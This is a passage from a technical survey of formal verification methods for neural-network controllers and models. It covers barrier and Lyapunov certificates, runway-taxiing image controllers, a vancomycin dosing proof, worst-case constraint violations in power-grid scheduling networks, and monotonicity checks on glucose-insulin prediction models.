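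In *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, Karg and Lucia use MILP to prove both properties for linear systems with two or more state variables. They start with a region of states bounded by flat faces. For each face, the solver finds how far the next state can extend in that direction, and the region is invariant if no next state crosses a face. To prove convergence, they first consider states close to the target, where the same neurons stay on and the controller is therefore linear. Standard control theory can determine whether this linear controller drives the deviation to zero. They then unroll the loop and use the solver to show that every starting state enters this neighborhood after some number of steps.

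Trained networks usually fail the convergence check because their command at the target is slightly different from zero, so the system settles away from the target. Karg and Lucia correct this without retraining. They change the weights of the last layer as little as possible, so that near the target the network exactly matches the best linear controller.

The paper's test controller had ten neurons, with two state variables limited to ±5 and a command limited to ±1. One step was enough to prove that the starting region was invariant, and after six steps every state was in the neighborhood where convergence is certain. The paper calls the system a double integrator, which means a position controlled through its acceleration, but the printed matrices describe an undamped oscillator. The proofs assume an exact linear model and no disturbances.

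For nonlinear machines, the invariant region may have a complicated shape. A certificate describes it with a function of the state, which can itself be a neural network. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give the conditions for one kind, the barrier certificate. Write x⁺ for the state that follows x. In the basic version, a function B proves safety if there are numbers γ ≤ δ < η such that

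- B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state,
- B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state, and
- B(x⁺) ≤ δ whenever B(x) ≤ δ.

The system starts at or below the level δ and can never rise above it, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In the tank, B can be the distance from the target, |x|, with γ and δ equal to 4 and η equal to 5. A Lyapunov function V proves convergence instead. It must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decrease at every step, so V(x⁺) < V(x). In the tank, |x| meets these conditions too.

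These conditions are output limits on a larger network. Joining the controller, a model of the machine and V gives a network that outputs V(x) − V(x⁺), and the verifier has to prove that this output is positive. The limit of zero comes from control theory, so nobody has to choose a tolerance. The proof has to hold at every state the certificate covers. If the proof fails, the system may still be safe, and another certificate might prove that it is.

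Ladner and colleagues describe two sets of certificate problems in the annual verification competition. LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each problem covers a ring of states where V lies between two values. The ring excludes the target, where V can't decrease any further. The drone's equations contain sines and cosines, so the designers replaced them with a small ReLU network, and the proof again concerns a learned model. The other set, cersyve, has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier must show, over the whole bounded state space, that the certified region contains no forbidden state and that the system can't leave it.

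Covering a whole state space usually becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Alavi and colleagues avoid this for monotone systems, where a larger state now never leads to a smaller one later. An example is a road network where more cars now never mean fewer cars a minute later. They also require every state larger than an unsafe one to be unsafe. They can then choose a B that never decreases when a state variable increases. The largest value of B one step after any state in a box then comes from the box's upper corner, so one simulator run from that corner bounds B for the whole box. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. The simulator runs do not check that the system is monotone, so the engineer has to know from its physics that it is.

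### Controllers that work from images

For a camera-based controller, the input region is hard to define. Yang and Rinard described their idealized road with a formula, but real scenes rarely have one. A region made of small pixel changes to a known image doesn't cover a skid mark or different lighting. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, instead trained a network to generate the images.

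Their controller steers a Cessna along a runway at 5 m/s, using a camera on the wing. It estimates the aircraft's sideways position p in meters and its heading error θ in degrees, then commands a steering angle of −0.74p − 0.44θ. They trained a generator to produce a runway image from p, θ and two latent variables, numbers that represent other variation in the scene. A second network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish the generator's images from real examples, while the generator learned to produce images that the discriminator would classify as real. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so the input region can be a range of positions and headings.

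Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle over every image the generator could produce, then worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. If the aircraft starts within 10 m of the centerline and 10° of the right heading, the set of cells it could occupy shrinks within 16 seconds to a small invariant region near the center. They could not prove that an aircraft near the edge and pointing outward stays on the runway, and some such aircraft probably do leave it.

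Like the first tank calculation, this method introduces error by bounding the state and the command separately. It adds more by rounding every result outward to whole cells. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced both errors. On the taxiing problem, the original method gave a final region of 661 cells. Keeping the link between state and command reduced it to 383, and analyzing two steps at a time, which halves the number of roundings, reduced it to 240.

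Another way to preserve the link is to bound the command with a formula in the state. For the tank, the command always lies within 0.5 of −x/2 when the level is within 4 cm of the target. The next level is therefore within 0.5 of x/2, which gives the correct limit of 2.5 cm. The LinearizeNN competition problems, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, require this kind of proof for the taxiing network. In each region, the output must stay within a stated margin of a linear formula in the inputs. When the designers wrote these problems, the competition's specification format could not relate outputs to inputs, so they added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer.

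Cai and colleagues also studied a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, using images from a generator that takes the distance and four latent variables as inputs. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. In simulations, 3,463 of the cells led to unsafe outcomes. Analyzing one step at a time, they could not prove any of the remaining cells safe, even those where the car was far away and almost stationary.

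Rounding to whole cells explains this failure. Each cell is 0.6 m long, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. A car moving at 0.3 m/s travels only 1.5 cm in that time, but if it starts at the edge of a cell, this is enough to enter the next one. The method then treats the whole of the next cell as reachable and repeats the calculation from there. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the bounds reach the obstacle 60 m away, although the car would have moved only 1.5 m.

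Cai and colleagues proved 384 cells safe when they analyzed two steps at a time, and 2,669 when they analyzed three. They then made the controller act five times a second instead of twenty. The car braked slightly worse, and the number of cells with unsafe simulations rose by 4.4%. But the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, so an engineer who chose the design with more proven cells would have picked the slightly worse controller.

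All of these proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. For the taxiing generator, Katz, Corso and colleagues took 10,000 training images from a flight simulator, all showing the same 200-meter stretch of runway. The original generator was too complex for the verifier, so they trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it. Extreme values of the latent variables often gave distorted images, so they reduced the range of each variable from ±1 to ±0.8 before the final proof. A real photograph taken in the rain could easily fall outside the remaining set of images.

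To measure coverage, they used the verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. By this measure, an alternative generator that drew only the gaps between the centerline dashes was worse, though a proof with it might have been easier because it would have covered fewer images. With either generator, a proof does not bound the controller's command for a camera image that differs even slightly from every generated image, unless the specification also allows for pixel noise.

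Generators can also test an estimator. In the competition's cGAN problems, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than the one given to the generator. This resembles Yang and Rinard's accuracy proof, with the generator in place of the formula. But the estimator here is the discriminator from the generator's own training, so its estimate could match the distance given to the generator even when that distance would be wrong for a real camera image.

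### A drug dose with no time limit

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) combines a network bound with a theorem that covers any number of doses. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network, which has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, recommends a dose every 12 hours from the patient's current concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

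In their model, a dose D raises the concentration after a time t by

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it removes it, and V the volume the drug spreads through. The rise peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. If kₐ is twice kₑ, for instance, the peak is D/(2V). With a volume of 50 liters, a dose of 1,000 mg then raises the concentration by at most 10 mg per liter. If the safe limit is 40 and the current concentration is 25, the network may recommend up to 1,500 mg.

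Writing κ for the peak rise per unit of dose and c for the current concentration, the property is

c + κ·(recommended dose) ≤ safe limit.

The property is linear in the network's input and output because κ is a fixed number for each patient, even though the model contains exponentials. The neural network solver Marabou can therefore check it for every concentration up to the safe limit and for wide ranges of the other four inputs. As with Zakrzewski's fuel table, the acceptable output changes with the input.

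Sirman and colleagues prove the rest in Rocq, which checks every step of a mathematical proof. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose is due. If the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, the contributions of all earlier doses are already falling. The new dose adds at most κ times its size, and the checked property keeps the total within the limit. The same reasoning applies at the next dose, so the concentration never exceeds the limit, however long the treatment lasts. Vehicle, a specification language, translates one description of the property for both Marabou and Rocq, which avoids the risk of proving slightly different statements in the two programs.

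The Rocq proof assumes Marabou's result, so an error in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the theorem. The theorem also counts only the drug from the network's own doses. It leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood, even though that drug affects the choice of the first dose. The same argument would cover that earlier drug if its concentration were already falling.

The medical model is also simple. It treats the body as a single compartment and the drug as an oral dose, although hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated data from 50 patients and did not evaluate how well it doses. The proof rules out overdoses but not doses too small to treat the infection.

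## From 2020: worst-case limit violations in power-grid models

The vancomycin network had to meet one safety limit, but a network that schedules a power grid has to meet hundreds at once and will almost certainly break at least one for some inputs. Researchers therefore ask how large the worst violation can be, as well as whether one exists.

### Scheduling a power grid

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of choosing each generator's output so that the grid meets demand at the lowest cost without exceeding any generator or line limits. Grid and electricity market operators solve it repeatedly as demand changes.

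Suppose a town's demand d varies between 60 and 100 megawatts (MW). A cheap power station outside the town can produce up to 100 MW, but the line into town can carry only 80 MW. An expensive generator in the town can produce up to 30 MW. The cheapest schedule uses only the power station until demand reaches 80 MW, then uses the town's generator for the rest. The station's best output is therefore d − ReLU(d − 80), which a ReLU network can represent exactly.

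Conventional solvers can find such schedules, but operators increasingly want them for many possible combinations of demand and renewable generation. *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 1,000 scenarios in five minutes. A conventional solver was fast enough for that on the paper's test grids of 118 and 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect), taking about a tenth of a second per scenario, but solving times rise steeply on larger grids. A neural network trained on solved examples needs only one pass per scenario, and the paper's networks were roughly 90 to 220 times as fast as the solver.

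### Why "does it hold?" is the wrong question

Manufacturers' ratings for generators and lines provide the output limits, and the laws of electric circuits determine how much power each line carries. Unlike the Airbus experts, who chose a tolerance for stresses, the engineer doesn't have to choose one here, but still has to choose the input region, usually a range for each load.

Now suppose a trained network sets the power station's output to d − 0.8·ReLU(d − 78), and the town's generator makes up the difference. This is close to the best schedule, but when demand is 100 MW, the station sends 82.4 MW down a line rated for 80 MW.

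Errors like this are hard to avoid because the cheapest schedule normally runs some equipment exactly at its limit. Any error in the wrong direction, however small, then breaks the limit. A yes-or-no check would reject both a network that overloads a line by 0.01 MW and one that overloads it by 1,000 MW.

A schedule's cost does not show whether it stays within network limits, because breaking a limit can save money. In *ML-OPF-Bench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report that a linear regression on a 300-bus grid produced schedules that cost 0.003% less than the true optimum but violated network limits.

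### The worst violation as an optimization problem

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, turned the search for the worst violation into an optimization problem. Let d be the list of demands, D the region they can vary in, and p̂(d) the schedule that follows from the network's output. The worst violation of a generator limit is

ν_gen = max over d in D and generators i of max(p̂ᵢ(d) − pᵢᵐᵃˣ, pᵢᵐⁱⁿ − p̂ᵢ(d), 0),

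where pᵢᵐⁱⁿ and pᵢᵐᵃˣ are generator i's limits. For lines it is

ν_line = max over d in D and lines l of max(|Σⱼ Hₗⱼ·(p̂ⱼ(d) − dⱼ)| − Fₗ, 0).

Here p̂ⱼ(d) − dⱼ is generation minus demand at bus j, and Fₗ is the line's limit. Hₗⱼ, which comes from the circuit laws, is the extra flow through line l for each megawatt added at bus j. In the town example, the violation is zero up to a demand of 88 MW and then grows as 0.2·(d − 88), so ν_line is 2.4 MW.

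Both problems are MILPs because the line flows are linear in the network's outputs. If the solver finishes, it returns the exact maximum violation and the demands that cause it. If it runs out of time, it still returns an upper bound on the violation.

The network does not predict the output of one generator, the slack generator, which makes up the difference between demand and the other generators' output. Errors in the other generators' predicted outputs therefore add up in the slack generator. If 18 generators are each set 10 MW too low, it has to produce an extra 180 MW.

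### Sampling against proof

Venzke and colleagues tested seven standard grids with 9 to 300 buses, letting each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Each neural network had three layers of 50 neurons. They compared the worst violation among 100,000 sampled cases with the worst the solver found. The table gives the results in megawatts for five of the grids, averaged over five networks per grid.

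| Buses | Full demand | Generators, sampled | Generators, solver | Lines, sampled | Lines, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 6,254 | 52 | 271 | 37 | 120 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 149 | 998 | 16 | 511 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 228 | 1,563 | 180 | 974 |
| 300 | 23,526 | 475 | 3,659 | 693 | 3,449 |

The average prediction error on unseen test cases was below 1% of generator range for every grid, yet on the 118-bus grid a generator could exceed its limit by almost a quarter of full demand. The worst violation found by the solver was on average 6.7 times the worst found by sampling, and 32.7 times for the lines in the 118-bus grid. In 18 of the 35 networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the slack generator.

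Sampling does badly because the worst cases lie at the edges of the input region. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, every load was at one end of its range in the worst case. With 99 independent loads, as on the 118-bus grid, a random sample has about a 1 in 6 × 10²⁹ chance of putting every load in the same half of its range as in the worst case. High and low loads also tend to cancel out. If the 99 loads were equal in size, total demand would be between 76.5% and 83.5% of the maximum in about 99.7% of samples, so testing would provide little information about a grid near full load.

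Some of these corner cases may never occur in practice. Loads in one region tend to rise and fall together, but a box allows one town to be at its peak while its neighbor is at its minimum. Linear constraints on the demands, like the limit on the sum of the valve network's readings, would exclude such combinations and could lower the worst case.

The proof also relies on sampling. To speed up the solver, Venzke and colleagues fixed any neuron that was always on, or always off, in the sampled data, which was 56.5% of the neurons on average. But a neuron that stays off in 100,000 samples might still switch on at some other input, and the solver would then exclude that input or evaluate it incorrectly. The results are strict guarantees only if none of the fixed neurons can ever switch. Bounding each neuron over the whole region would avoid the problem.

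Venzke and colleagues also bounded the distance between the network's schedule and the best one. This requires a description of the best schedule, which is the solution of a linear optimization problem. A schedule is optimal exactly when it satisfies the KKT conditions, a set of equations and inequalities. Each limit has a price, equal to the saving from relaxing it by one megawatt, and the conditions require that price to be zero unless the equipment is at its limit. Each of these either-or conditions can be encoded with one 0-or-1 variable, so a single MILP can describe both schedules and maximize the distance between them.

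On the 118-bus grid, a generator's output could be wrong by 2.7 times its operating range, but the extra cost never exceeded 1.6% of the cost at full demand. The solver could not finish this harder calculation within three hours for the two largest grids.

### Training with the laws of the grid

The KKT conditions can also improve training. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) trained a network to predict the prices as well as the schedule, and penalized it whenever the two together failed the conditions. This penalty doesn't require solved examples, so half of their 100,000 samples were demands without a computed best schedule. They also tried a simpler penalty that grows exponentially with the violation of generator limits. The table shows the worst violations in megawatts, again computed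 by MILP.

| Buses | Limit | Ordinary training | Exponential penalty | KKT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | generators | 365 | 144 | 133 |
| 39 | lines | 146 | 87 | 54 |
| 118 | generators | 572 | 177 | 209 |
| 118 | lines | 252 | 114 | 95 |
| 162 | generators | 1,725 | 672 | 696 |
| 162 | lines | 1,224 | 657 | 475 |

Both penalties cut the worst generator violation by about 60% or more. The simpler one did about as well as the KKT penalty on generators but worse on lines. Training took almost three times as long, and on the 118-bus grid the KKT penalty raised the average prediction error from 0.68% to 1.24%. No violation fell to zero, which is unsurprising because the penalties apply only at sampled demands.

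### From linear equations to sines and products

All the results so far use the DC approximation. Despite its name, this is a linear model of an alternating-current (AC) grid. The full AC equation for the power that enters the grid at bus i is

pᵢ = Vᵢ · Σⱼ Vⱼ·(Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ).

V is the voltage at a bus, θᵢⱼ is the difference in phase angle between buses i and j, and G and B are constants of the lines. A similar equation governs reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but still loads the equipment. The DC approximation ignores reactive power and line resistance, sets every voltage to 1 (its nominal value) and replaces sin θ with θ.

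Approximating the sine of the angle by the angle itself causes an error of 0.5% at 10 degrees and 4.7% at 30. If the voltages at both ends of a line are 5% low, the line carries about 10% less power than the approximation assumes for the same angle. A proof that no line is overloaded in the DC model therefore does not guarantee the same for the real grid.

The AC equations turn the exact worst-case problem from a MILP into a mixed-integer quadratic program, which Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) call intractable in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*. They started from a looser problem that is easier to solve and repeatedly added constraints where it was too loose. On grids of 14 to 200 buses, this often gave much tighter guarantees than Gurobi.

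Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used bound propagation instead and included the bounds in training. They compared two designs. A "power network" predicts generator outputs and voltages, and a conventional power-flow solver then calculates the rest of the grid. The solver guarantees that supply matches demand, but it is iterative, so bounds cannot be propagated through it and the line flows remain unverified. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, and direct formulas then give everything else.

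The voltage network expresses each voltage as two coordinates instead of a size and an angle, which removes the sines and cosines. Currents are then linear in the voltages, and power is a sum of products of voltages and currents, which linear limits can enclose. The size of a current with coordinates x and y is √(x² + y²). For nonnegative coordinates, this lies between

max(x, y, (x + y)/√2) and max(x, y) + 0.414·min(x, y).

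For coordinates of 3 and 4, the true size is 5 and the limits are 4.95 and 5.24.

During training, CROWN computes an upper bound on each violation over the whole range of demands. Training aims to reduce both the average of these bounds and the prediction error. The slower, more precise α-β-CROWN then checks the finished network. It can only determine whether a given limit holds, so Giraud and colleagues ran a binary search over the size of the violation. The table shows violations of generators' active-power limits for the voltage networks, converted to megawatts.

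| Buses | Full demand | Test cases, ordinary | Test cases, bound-trained | Proven bound, ordinary | Proven bound, bound-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 1,250 | 10 | 30 | 6,889 | 73 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 121 | 148 | 7,098 | 232 |
| 300 | 23,847 | 380 | 370 | 17,185 | 1,720 |
| 793 | 13,218 | 75 | 76 | 382,000 | 466 |

The upper bound on the worst violation fell from 382,000 to 466 MW, but the first figure is 29 times the demand of the whole grid. It mostly reflects how loose the bounds were when the time limit expired, as Giraud and colleagues acknowledge. The worst violation on test cases hardly changed. The new training clearly made the networks easier to verify, but there is much less evidence that it reduced their true worst violation. For the bound-trained 793-bus network, that violation is between 76 and 466 MW.

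The training also made it possible to prove the 57-bus grid free of line overloads. On the 793-bus grid, it reduced the bound on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times, which is still too large for an operator to accept. Because the training reduces an average, a few generators can keep large violations. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator limits had proven violations below 0.5% of capacity, but one generator's was 10.8%.

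The voltage network's main weakness is power balance, because its voltages may imply that a town receives more or less power than it demanded. On the 793-bus grid, the average match at individual loads was 89.5% with ordinary training and 84.9% with the new method. Giraud and colleagues measured this mismatch on test cases but did not bound its worst case, so a network could stay within all the verified limits and still leave a town short of power.

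These proofs get harder as a network gains neurons or outputs. *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (2026) argues for much smaller networks partly for this reason, and calls formal verification a primary barrier to using neural networks on the grid.

### Building the check into the network

The ml4acopf problems in the annual verification competition also use the AC equations. As Ladner and colleagues explain, each network has two parts. The first is an ordinary ReLU network that predicts a schedule from the active and reactive loads. The second calculates by how much this schedule violates each constraint, using sines, cosines, squares and sigmoid functions. The designers put these formulas inside the network because the specification format they used does not support trigonometric functions.

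The specification then only has to limit the final outputs. In the town example, the second part would compute ReLU(flow − 80), and the property might be that this number never exceeds 3 MW. The network above satisfies that property. The real problems cover four kinds of constraint: power balance at each bus, line limits, generator limits and voltage limits.

Several checks can also share one output. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) converts a set of possible violations into ReLU layers, so that a verifier can find the worst one in a single run. ReLUs can compute the larger of two numbers, and repeating this step gives the maximum of any number of violations.

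The ml4acopf properties are closer to local robustness than to Venzke and colleagues' guarantees. Each starts from a set of loads with a known feasible schedule and allows small changes to those loads. The designers adjusted the size of the changes and the permitted violation until a simple gradient-based attack no longer found a counterexample easily. Although the constraints come from the grid, the permitted violation depends on the strength of that attack, so a proof does not show that the equipment could withstand a violation of that size.

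### Margin, repair or rejection

An operator who knows the worst violation can leave a margin for it, for example by using the network on a narrower range of demands than it was trained on. In the town, limiting demand to between 68 and 92 MW cuts the worst overload from 2.4 to 0.8 MW. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed each load's range by the same proportion on three grids, every worst-case figure fell to less than 20% of its original value.

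The other way is to train the network with tighter limits than the real ones. The limits can be tightened only so far, because the grid still has to meet demand. In the town, the line and the local generator can together supply 110 MW, so tightening both limits by more than 9.1% would make a demand of 100 MW impossible to meet. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the limits could be tightened by at most 7.0%, 16.7% and 21.6% for grids of 30, 118 and 300 buses.

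They then trained networks with a 7% margin. On the 118-bus grid, the share of test cases with no violation rose from 54% to 100%, and the other two grids also reached 100%. A search over all allowed demands still found violations of up to 44% of a limit on the 118-bus grid and 253% on the 300-bus grid.

To remove limit violations, Zhao and colleagues used a MILP solver to find the worst demands, added solved examples near those demands to the training data, and retrained the networks. They repeated this until the worst violation of the tightened limits was no larger than the margin, which took at most 52 rounds. The resulting networks satisfy the real limits for every allowed demand, and their schedules cost on average 0.03% to 0.43% more than the optimum. The guarantee applies to the DC model and does not account for its differences from the real grid.

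The more common approach is to repair each schedule after the network produces it. An operator can check a single schedule quickly and, if it fails, move it to the nearest one within the limits or run a conventional solver. On a congested 118-bus grid, Liu, He and colleagues found that the prediction error of their top-ranked AC method rose from 0.3% to 87%, and that mainly the methods with a repair step stayed within the limits. Repairs take time, however, and are needed most often when the grid is under stress. With a proof, the operator can know in advance which repairs will never be needed, such as those for line overloads on Venzke and colleagues' 57-bus grid.

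Cutting a generator's output back to its limit is only a partial repair. If a generator is 466 MW over, other generators have to supply that power, and the line flows change. A proof about the lines then no longer applies unless it accounted for the cut. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* examines how far a repair can move a schedule in the worst case. The exact answer could be computed for grids of 3 and 14 buses, but at 37 buses the best result left a 55% gap between the upper and lower bounds.

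If the violation is too large for a margin and repairs would take too long, the operator should reject the network. The network for the 118-bus grid, with its 998 MW violation, is an obvious candidate. But the solver also returns the demands that cause the violation, so an engineer can first check whether those demands could occur together. If they could, the network needs more training near those demands.

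## From 2020: monotonicity and rate-of-change rules, with glucose prediction as the test case

The human body has no rated limits like those of a power line, and doctors often know only the direction of an effect. In people with type 1 diabetes, for example, extra insulin lowers blood glucose, but the size of the drop varies from patient to patient. A specification can express this knowledge as monotonicity, which means that raising one input, with the others fixed, never moves the output in the wrong direction. Monotonicity is a relational property, because it compares the network's outputs on two inputs. Aviation engineers want similar rules for models of remaining life and braking distance.

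### Accurate models that get insulin backwards

An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that predicts glucose and chooses the dose. Commercial devices can lower glucose but can't raise it, so a patient who gets too much insulin has to drink something sugary. Very low glucose can cause coma or death. If the prediction model has learned that insulin raises glucose, the algorithm may respond to low glucose by giving more insulin.

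Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, tested three small ReLU networks they had trained on data from a clinical trial. Each network uses the past 30 minutes of glucose readings and insulin doses, at five-minute intervals, to predict glucose an hour ahead. The first has a standard layout, and the second processes glucose and insulin separately in its first layer. The third has the same layout as the second, but its training prevents weights leaving the insulin inputs from being positive and later weights on the same paths from being negative, so extra insulin can never raise the prediction.

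| Model | Root-mean-square error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | Extra insulin never raises the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46 | 63% | false |
| Split | 47 | 62% | false |
| Split, with sign limits | 46 | 61% | proved |
| "Glucose stays the same" | 56 | 58% | true, since it ignores insulin |

The three networks are about equally accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the fault. In the split network, an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the prediction by about 25 mg/dL. One counterexample uses a real glucose trace that falls from 81 to a dangerously low 43 mg/dL. Increasing a single earlier dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raises the prediction from 181 to 208 mg/dL.

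In the solver's first counterexamples, glucose jumped up and down in a way rarely seen in patients. Kushner and colleagues therefore repeated the check on 10,800 real glucose traces, varying only the insulin. The largest violations were nearly the same size.

They attribute the violations to people taking large doses just before meals. The meal raises glucose, and the insulin doesn't bring it down until one to two hours later. Meals are not an input to the network, because patients log them unreliably, so the network learns to associate the insulin with the rise. The researchers had removed sequences with a recorded meal between the last input and the predicted reading, so this explanation depends on meals that patients ate earlier or did not log. It fits their finding that the violations were smaller when glucose was high, because patients with high glucose often take insulin without eating,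 and their glucose then falls. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) similarly warns that data-driven glucose models can learn patterns that are not causal unless their designers constrain them.

A model that ignores insulin satisfies this rule, just as a constant network passes every stability test, but a controller that relied on it would calculate no benefit from any dose. To exclude such models, the specification would also need to set a minimum effect per unit of insulin, and that minimum differs between patients.

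### Three ways to check the rule

Suppose a network predicts glucose from the current level g, between 100 and 200 mg/dL, and a dose u, between 0 and 5 units:

f(g, u) = g − 20u + 30·ReLU(u − g/50).

At a glucose level of 100, each of the first two units of insulin lowers the prediction by 20 mg/dL, but every further unit raises it by 10. A network could learn this pattern from meal doses, since a large dose at a moderate glucose level usually means the patient is about to eat.

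Kushner and colleagues compare two copies of the network. Both copies receive the same g, but one receives the dose u and the other u + s, where s is between 0 and 0.1. A final layer subtracts the first output from the second:

z = f(g, u + s) − f(g, u).

The rule holds if z is never positive, which turns a relational property into an ordinary output limit on a larger network. Here the maximum of z is 1, so the rule fails. With g = 100, for example, a dose of 3 units gives a prediction of 70 and 3.1 units gives 71. Checking steps of up to 0.1 units covers any increase in this dose range, because a larger increase is a series of small ones. The solver has to account for the inputs that the copies share. Each copy's output lies between 60 and 200, so bounding the copies separately would only show that z is between −140 and 140.

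The second approach bounds the slope and needs only one copy of the network. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) use it in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, relying on the fact that a ReLU network's slope depends only on which neurons are on. In the example, the slope with respect to the dose is −20 + 30t, where t is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. A MILP solver finds the largest slope over all the on/off settings that can occur in the region. The largest slope is 10, so the rule is false. If the dose can't exceed 1.5 units, the neuron never switches on, so the slope is always −20 and the rule holds.

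For networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, this check took less than four seconds. In a deeper network, the slope contains products of on/off variables from different layers, which makes the problem much larger. Liu, Han and colleagues therefore divide a deep network into two-layer blocks and check that each block is monotone. This is sound but incomplete. For instance, two blocks that each reverse the direction form an increasing network, but both would fail the check. The researchers avoid such cases by training every block to be monotone.

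The third approach lists the network's linear pieces and reads the slope in each. The example has two:

- For u below g/50, f = g − 20u.
- For u above g/50, f = 0.4g + 10u.

The coefficients of u are −20 and 10, so the rule fails exactly where the dose exceeds one unit per 50 mg/dL of glucose. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) find the pieces by starting in one and moving to its neighbors, switching one neuron at a time. A linear program checks whether each neighbor exists within the region. A network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons had 91 pieces, far fewer than the roughly one million conceivable on/off settings. But as with exact star sets, the number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case.

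Listing the network's linear pieces is the most informative method for a small network, because it shows an engineer which doses to exclude. The two-copy method also works on networks that aren't piecewise linear, provided the verifier can bound the activation function, and it measures a violation in the output's own units.

Fixing one of the two inputs makes the second copy of the network unnecessary. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, did this for an airborne wildfire detector developed with the company Elbit Systems. Its network gives an infrared image a confidence score, which should not fall when the fire signal gets stronger. For each image, they computed the score at the original signal strength and then checked whether any strength up to twice as high could give a lower score, so the query had only one varying input. α-β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases within five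 minutes each, proving the property for 56% and finding counterexamples for 44%.

This version is weaker than monotonicity because it compares each score only with the score at the original strength. For example, a score would pass if it started at 0.6, rose to 0.9 and then dropped to 0.7 as the signal approached double strength.

### Building the rule into the network

An engineer can verify Kushner and colleagues' third network without a solver by multiplying the weights along each path from an insulin input to the output and confirming that no product is positive. But the sign limits also restrict the shape of the response. For fixed glucose readings, a ReLU network of this kind is convex in insulin, so each extra unit lowers the prediction by no more than the unit before it. The network therefore can't represent an insulin response whose effect per unit starts small and grows with the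 dose.

This restriction did not visibly affect accuracy on the glucose data, but it did in another task. Liu, Han and colleagues predicted the number of comments on blog posts from 276 inputs, eight of which should never lower the prediction. A network with non-negative weights had an error of 0.168. A network of the same size trained with a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction had an error of 0.158. Like the power-grid penalties, this one applies only at sampled points, so they ran the MILP check after training. If the network failed the check, they multiplied the penalty by ten and trained again.

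A sign check would have rejected many of the networks that this procedure certifies. In one of them, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths had a negative product even though the network as a whole was increasing. The same problem occurs in the dose example if we change the weight of 30 to 15. The slopes are then −20 and −5, so the rule holds, but the path through the ReLU still has a positive product.

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, instead keep the network close to a simpler model that obeys the rule. Their reference is a linear glucose model whose insulin weights must be negative. They divide the input space into cells and sample the reference model in each cell to estimate its lowest value L and highest value U. The constrained network then outputs

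L + σ(f)·(U − L),

where σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore always stays between L and U.

They trained the networks on data from a simulated patient, then raised the insulin in test inputs by random amounts and recorded how far the glucose prediction rose. The table gives the results, which have no units in the paper's own table.

| Training | Largest violation | Average violation |
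|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.84 | 1.315 |
| Penalty for departing from the reference | 3.81 | 1.245 |
| Constrained, 1,000 cells | 0.92 | 0.0092 |
| Constrained, 1,500 cells | 0.20 | 0.0027 |
| Constrained, 2,000 cells | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

Prediction error was similar for all the methods. Some violations remain because the guarantee limits how far the network's predictions can be from the reference model's, but not whether they rise or fall. If the reference model's prediction falls from 160 to 150 mg/dL across a cell as insulin increases, the network's could still rise from 152 to 158. Smaller cells restrict such rises more. The violations were measured on sampled inputs, so the true maximum may be higher.

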